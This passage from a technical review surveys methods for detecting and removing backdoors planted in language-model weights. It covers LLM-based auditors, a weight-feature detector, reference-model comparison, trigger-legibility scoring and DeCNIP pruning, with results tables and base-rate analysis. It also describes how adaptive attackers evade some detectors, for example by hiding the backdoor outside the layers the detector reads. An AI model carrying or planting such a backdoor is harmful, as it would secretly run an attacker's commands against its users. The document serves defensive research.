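Zeng and colleagues also showed that dormant neurons can carry a backdoor in a language-model agent. They point out that these neurons are candidates for pruning because they have little effect on ordinary text, but leave open whether a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. In their own detection study, they examined the weights.

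### Audits by language models

The study used 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three open models, and 103 clean public ones. Zeng and colleagues first gave each checkpoint to two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit. Each auditor could read the weights and run the checkpoint for up to two hours, but had no reference model and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. It then had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

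| Auditor | Checkpoints | "Tampered" | "Clean" | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

(The last column includes four failed audits.)

A "tampered" answer from either auditor was good evidence, since both rarely gave it for clean checkpoints. A "clean" answer from Opus 5.5 was much weaker evidence, because it also gave that answer for 41% of the edited checkpoints. If a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a checkpoint has been tampered with, a "clean" from Opus 5.5 lowers that chance only to about 5%. An abstention from Astra lowers it to about 3%, because Astra abstained on nearly every clean checkpoint but on only about a quarter of the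 edited ones. However, Astra never called a checkpoint clean, so a user who needed that answer before installing a model would never get it.

An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 shows how an auditor can go wrong. In the session with an edited checkpoint, the auditor found all seven edited neurons, but an example in its instructions happened to name the location of one of them. In the session with the clean version, the auditor had the same instructions and saw an attention sink, a normal pattern in which a model attends heavily to a few tokens that carry little meaning, and mistook it for tampering.

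### A detector based on five features

Zeng and colleagues also built a faster detector that reads only the weights of the last layer of gated neurons and the model's output weights. It combines five features. Three describe the neuron with the largest outgoing weights, and two come from comparing all the neurons in the layer. The researchers trained the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean:

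| Feature | Edited checkpoints detected | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's two sets of incoming weights point in similar directions | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Its outgoing weights point towards one particular token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Its outgoing weights are unusually large | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Some neuron has an unusual product of its three weight sizes | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Some neuron ranks near the top or bottom for all three sizes | 85.7% | 32.3% |
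| All five together | 91.4% | 9.7% |

None of these features measures how active a neuron is or counts zeros. The detector works because a few neurons that must override the rest of the model need strong weights. Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for an edit that uses one neuron per token of the attacker's text. Under their assumptions, each edited neuron satisfies

size of g × size of u × size of outgoing weights ≥ required strength ÷ input factor

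The required strength is the minimum effect the edit must have on the model, and the input factor depends on the size of the numbers that enter the layer. If an attacker uses more neurons, the proof's guarantee for each one is weaker. The proof also covers only the raw product, but the detector uses a rescaled version.

The test results are promising but narrow. The 9.7% false-alarm rate comes from three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints came from one family of edits to the same three models, and variants of each edit could appear in both training and testing. As with DFBScanner, a backdoor in an earlier layer could leave the weights that the detector checks unchanged.

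*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) shows how badly a weight statistic can fail when the attack changes. The paper compares a hand-made statistic with a language model trained to answer questions about raw weights, such as whether a network has dead neurons. The language model's training included networks with harmless defects but none with backdoors. The statistic had an AUC of 0.93 on one kind of backdoor but only 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on a fainter version. The language model's AUC was between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four kinds tested. In a separate test on the first kind, it detected 94% of backdoored networks and flagged 20% of clean ones. However, the networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and feeding in a full-size model's weights this way would take far too much computing.

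### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Suppose 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, and a repository runs the five-feature detector on 10,000 uploads. Ten are tampered with, and the detector finds about nine of them. It also flags 9.7% of the 9,990 clean uploads, or about 967. The share of flags that are correct is

9 ÷ (9 + 967) ≈ 0.9%

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate, for half of the flags to be correct. A test on 31 clean checkpoints is too small to confirm a rate that low.

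The same calculation for the two language-model auditors gives better results, because they flagged fewer clean checkpoints:

| Share of checkpoints tampered with | Correct flags, five-feature detector | Correct flags, GPT-6 Astra | Correct flags, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 7% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 43% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 89% | 76% |

The figures for the auditors are rough because they rest on one and two false alarms. An audit can take up to two hours, which is too slow to run on every upload to a large repository. A repository could instead audit only the checkpoints that the detector flags. This would probably remove most false alarms, unless the detector and the auditor tend to make the same mistakes.

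The last row is closer to the situation of someone who already has reason to suspect the model, such as an unknown publisher or strange behaviour in use. For them, a flag from the detector is about as likely to be right as wrong, which would justify a closer look.

### Neural Sentinel

Another Microsoft researcher, Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether dormancy predicts how easily someone can alter a model. The paper's tools, called Neural Sentinel, define dormancy by weights instead of activations or effects. A row of weights is dormant if at least 80% of its weights are smaller than a threshold. Tanveer also tried to edit models so that a trigger would make them produce a set piece of text:

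| Model | Dormant rows at a threshold of 0.01 | Did the main attempt succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.009% | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.03% | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34% | yes |
| StableLM-1.6B | 0.40% | no |
| GPT-2 | 0.48% | yes |
| Phi-2 | 0.85% | yes |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.83% | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.02% | no |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.5% | no |

The main attempt failed on the three models with the most dormant rows, at the bottom of the table, which is evidence against the idea that idle capacity makes a model easier to alter. These failures don't show that dormancy protects a model, because three of four attempts on Gemma-2 with selected triggers succeeded, as did an attempt on OLMo-2 with different settings. Tanveer concludes that counts of dormant rows describe weights and do not show which neurons are inactive or safe to edit. The share of rows below a fixed threshold also depends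 on the overall scale of a model's weights.

Neural Sentinel also includes a scanner that can work without a reference model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and checks whether the model's output contains something like a command. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a test on 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

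The "suspicious" verdict was therefore almost useless. Rare tokens produce unusual activations in clean models too, so the scanner always found something odd. The "backdoored" verdict was more useful and produced no false alarms, but Tanveer had refined the rules on some of the same models. Even in an independent test with no false alarms among 17 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%. The verdict also requires output that looks like an action, so the scanner would not label a model "backdoored" if its backdoor only made it tell a particular lie.

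Tanveer also tried pruning rows with low activation, without the fine-tuning that completes fine-pruning. Before pruning, three of the edited models reliably showed their backdoor. Removing 1% of the rows stopped it in two of them, and removing 5% stopped it in the third, Phi-2. This is more encouraging than most recent results from image models, but Tanveer did not establish that the pruned models still worked well. One of the three, Phi-4-mini, was barely usable even before pruning, because the edit had raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from about 33 to about 10,900.

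### Comparing a model with its original

Zeng and colleagues recommend that repositories compare each checkpoint with a reference model, because the researchers' edits make large changes to a few sets of weights, whereas fine-tuning and compression spread small changes across many weights.

Comparing weights can reveal an edit that barely changes a model's outputs, as it did with the edited Phi-2. The edit changed about 0.0002% of the model's parameters. On eight test prompts, the average KL divergence was 0.000015, and the most likely next token never changed. But when Tanveer measured how far each row of weights had moved, one row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

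Direct edits are the easy case. Tanveer also compared three altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B, using a rule that flags a model if any row is more than three standard deviations above the average:

| Copy | Weight matrices changed | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit with a backdoor | 3 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned on data with a backdoor | 196 | 14.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 196 | 14.1 |

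The rule flagged all three models. The directly edited model stands out because few of its matrices changed, but the two fine-tuned copies look nearly the same as each other. Comparing a model with its original shows that someone has changed it, and often where, but not why.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gets further by comparing the suspect with several honest fine-tunes of the same original. The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary, then asks whether that effect is unusual:

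score = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The comparison is essential because most fine-tunes of a model strongly affect the same tokens. The effects of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, the highest-scoring token is often part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Without running the suspect model, it ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

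A defender needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which are realistic to get for a popular open model. The fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task, but differences in training can cause false alarms. In one test, the method flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms without losing any detections.

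Khilar also tested attackers who know the defence. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method reads and disguised those layers, the method identified the trigger in none of 16 models, although the change also destroyed the backdoor in four of them. When the attacker trained the model to lower the trigger's score, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and neither attack success nor clean accuracy fell. The trigger token still ranked first in at least one layer of every such model, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but would probably also have produced more false alarms.

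The score also gives little information about how the backdoor works. After all the weights that the method had read were restored to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger even though the backdoor no longer worked. A defender can use the result to choose inputs to test, but not to decide which neurons to remove.

The largest model in these experiments had about half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only method whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues saw a similar decline with model size in TrojAI. Success on small models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on the larger models people use as agents.

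Another comparison method, TRACE, compares a fine-tune with harmful and harmless ones, according to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026). To detect backdoors with triggers, it needed reference fine-tunes that contained backdoors, and it then reached an AUC of 0.72. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) turns differences in weights or activations into ranked lists of words and scores each method by how high the backdoor's target word appears. The score helps researchers compare methods, but it cannot serve as a detector because calculating it requires knowing the target word.

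### Pruning with trigger-like inputs

A defender who wants to repair a model can also stop looking for dormant neurons and look for neurons that respond to something like the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, do this with a method called DeCNIP. It targets backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse:

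1. Search for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.
2. Measure each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with such a string, and on ordinary and harmful requests without it.
3. Select the neurons whose activation changes most.
4. Shrink those neurons' weights to a small fraction of their size.

For neurons with positive activation in both cases, the method uses two conditions:

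a(with string) − a(without) > η

(a(with string) − a(without)) ÷ a(without) > λ

The thresholds η and λ require the increase to be large both in absolute terms and relative to the neuron's normal activation. A second rule covers activations that change sign. A neuron can therefore qualify even if it is active on ordinary requests, so the method can find shared neurons that pruning by dormancy would keep.

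Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP against four attacks on each of five models. The table gives average attack success:

| Model | No defence | Pruning for compression | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
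| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 29.9% | 22.6% | 2.9% |

DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, stopped attacks nearly as well as DeCNIP on the two Qwen models and better on Gemma, but more than half of the attacks still worked on the Llama models.

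The strings from the search were mostly gibberish and did not resemble the real triggers, but they worked almost as well. Average attack success was 2.9% when DeCNIP used these strings and 2.5% when the researchers gave it the real triggers. A defender apparently doesn't need the exact trigger to find the right neurons.

The search requires knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Li and colleagues looked for compliance with harmful requests, so their search could not target a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command during an ordinary task. Finding a string also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the search resembles a known method for getting past safety training that works on models without backdoors too.

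### What a signature adds

All these checks are ways to infer from a finished checkpoint whether someone has tampered with it. A publisher can make part of that inference unnecessary by signing the checkpoint's hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if even one weight does. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then confirm that the publisher signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

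A signed manifest can also record which model the checkpoint came from and how the publisher fine-tuned it. Zeng and colleagues mention two schemes that support such records: AIBOM, which lists the components of an AI system, and C2PA, which began as a way to certify photographs and video.

A hash without a trustworthy signature offers much less assurance. Tanveer points out that if the hash comes from the same untrusted source as the checkpoint, a match shows only that the user received the file the source meant to send. An attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish a correct hash for it.

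A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe. If an employee tampers with the weights before the company signs them, or the company unknowingly trains on data that contains a trigger, the signature will still be valid. A signature on the original also does not cover the compressed or fine-tuned copies that many people download, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Whoever makes such a copy has to sign it, and the user has to trust that person too.

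Signatures are most useful when combined with a comparison of weights. A signed original gives the defender a trusted reference model, and a signed record of later changes shows which differences to expect. If the record lists only compression but a few rows of weights have changed much more than the rest, the defender has a specific discrepancy to investigate. A user who needs no changes can accept only the signed original. This rules out later tampering, including edits that no efficient test could detect, but the user must still trust the original publisher.

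Zeng and colleagues therefore also advise users to limit what an agent can do. An agent without access to passwords or production systems cannot give an attacker access to them, even if its weights contain a backdoor.
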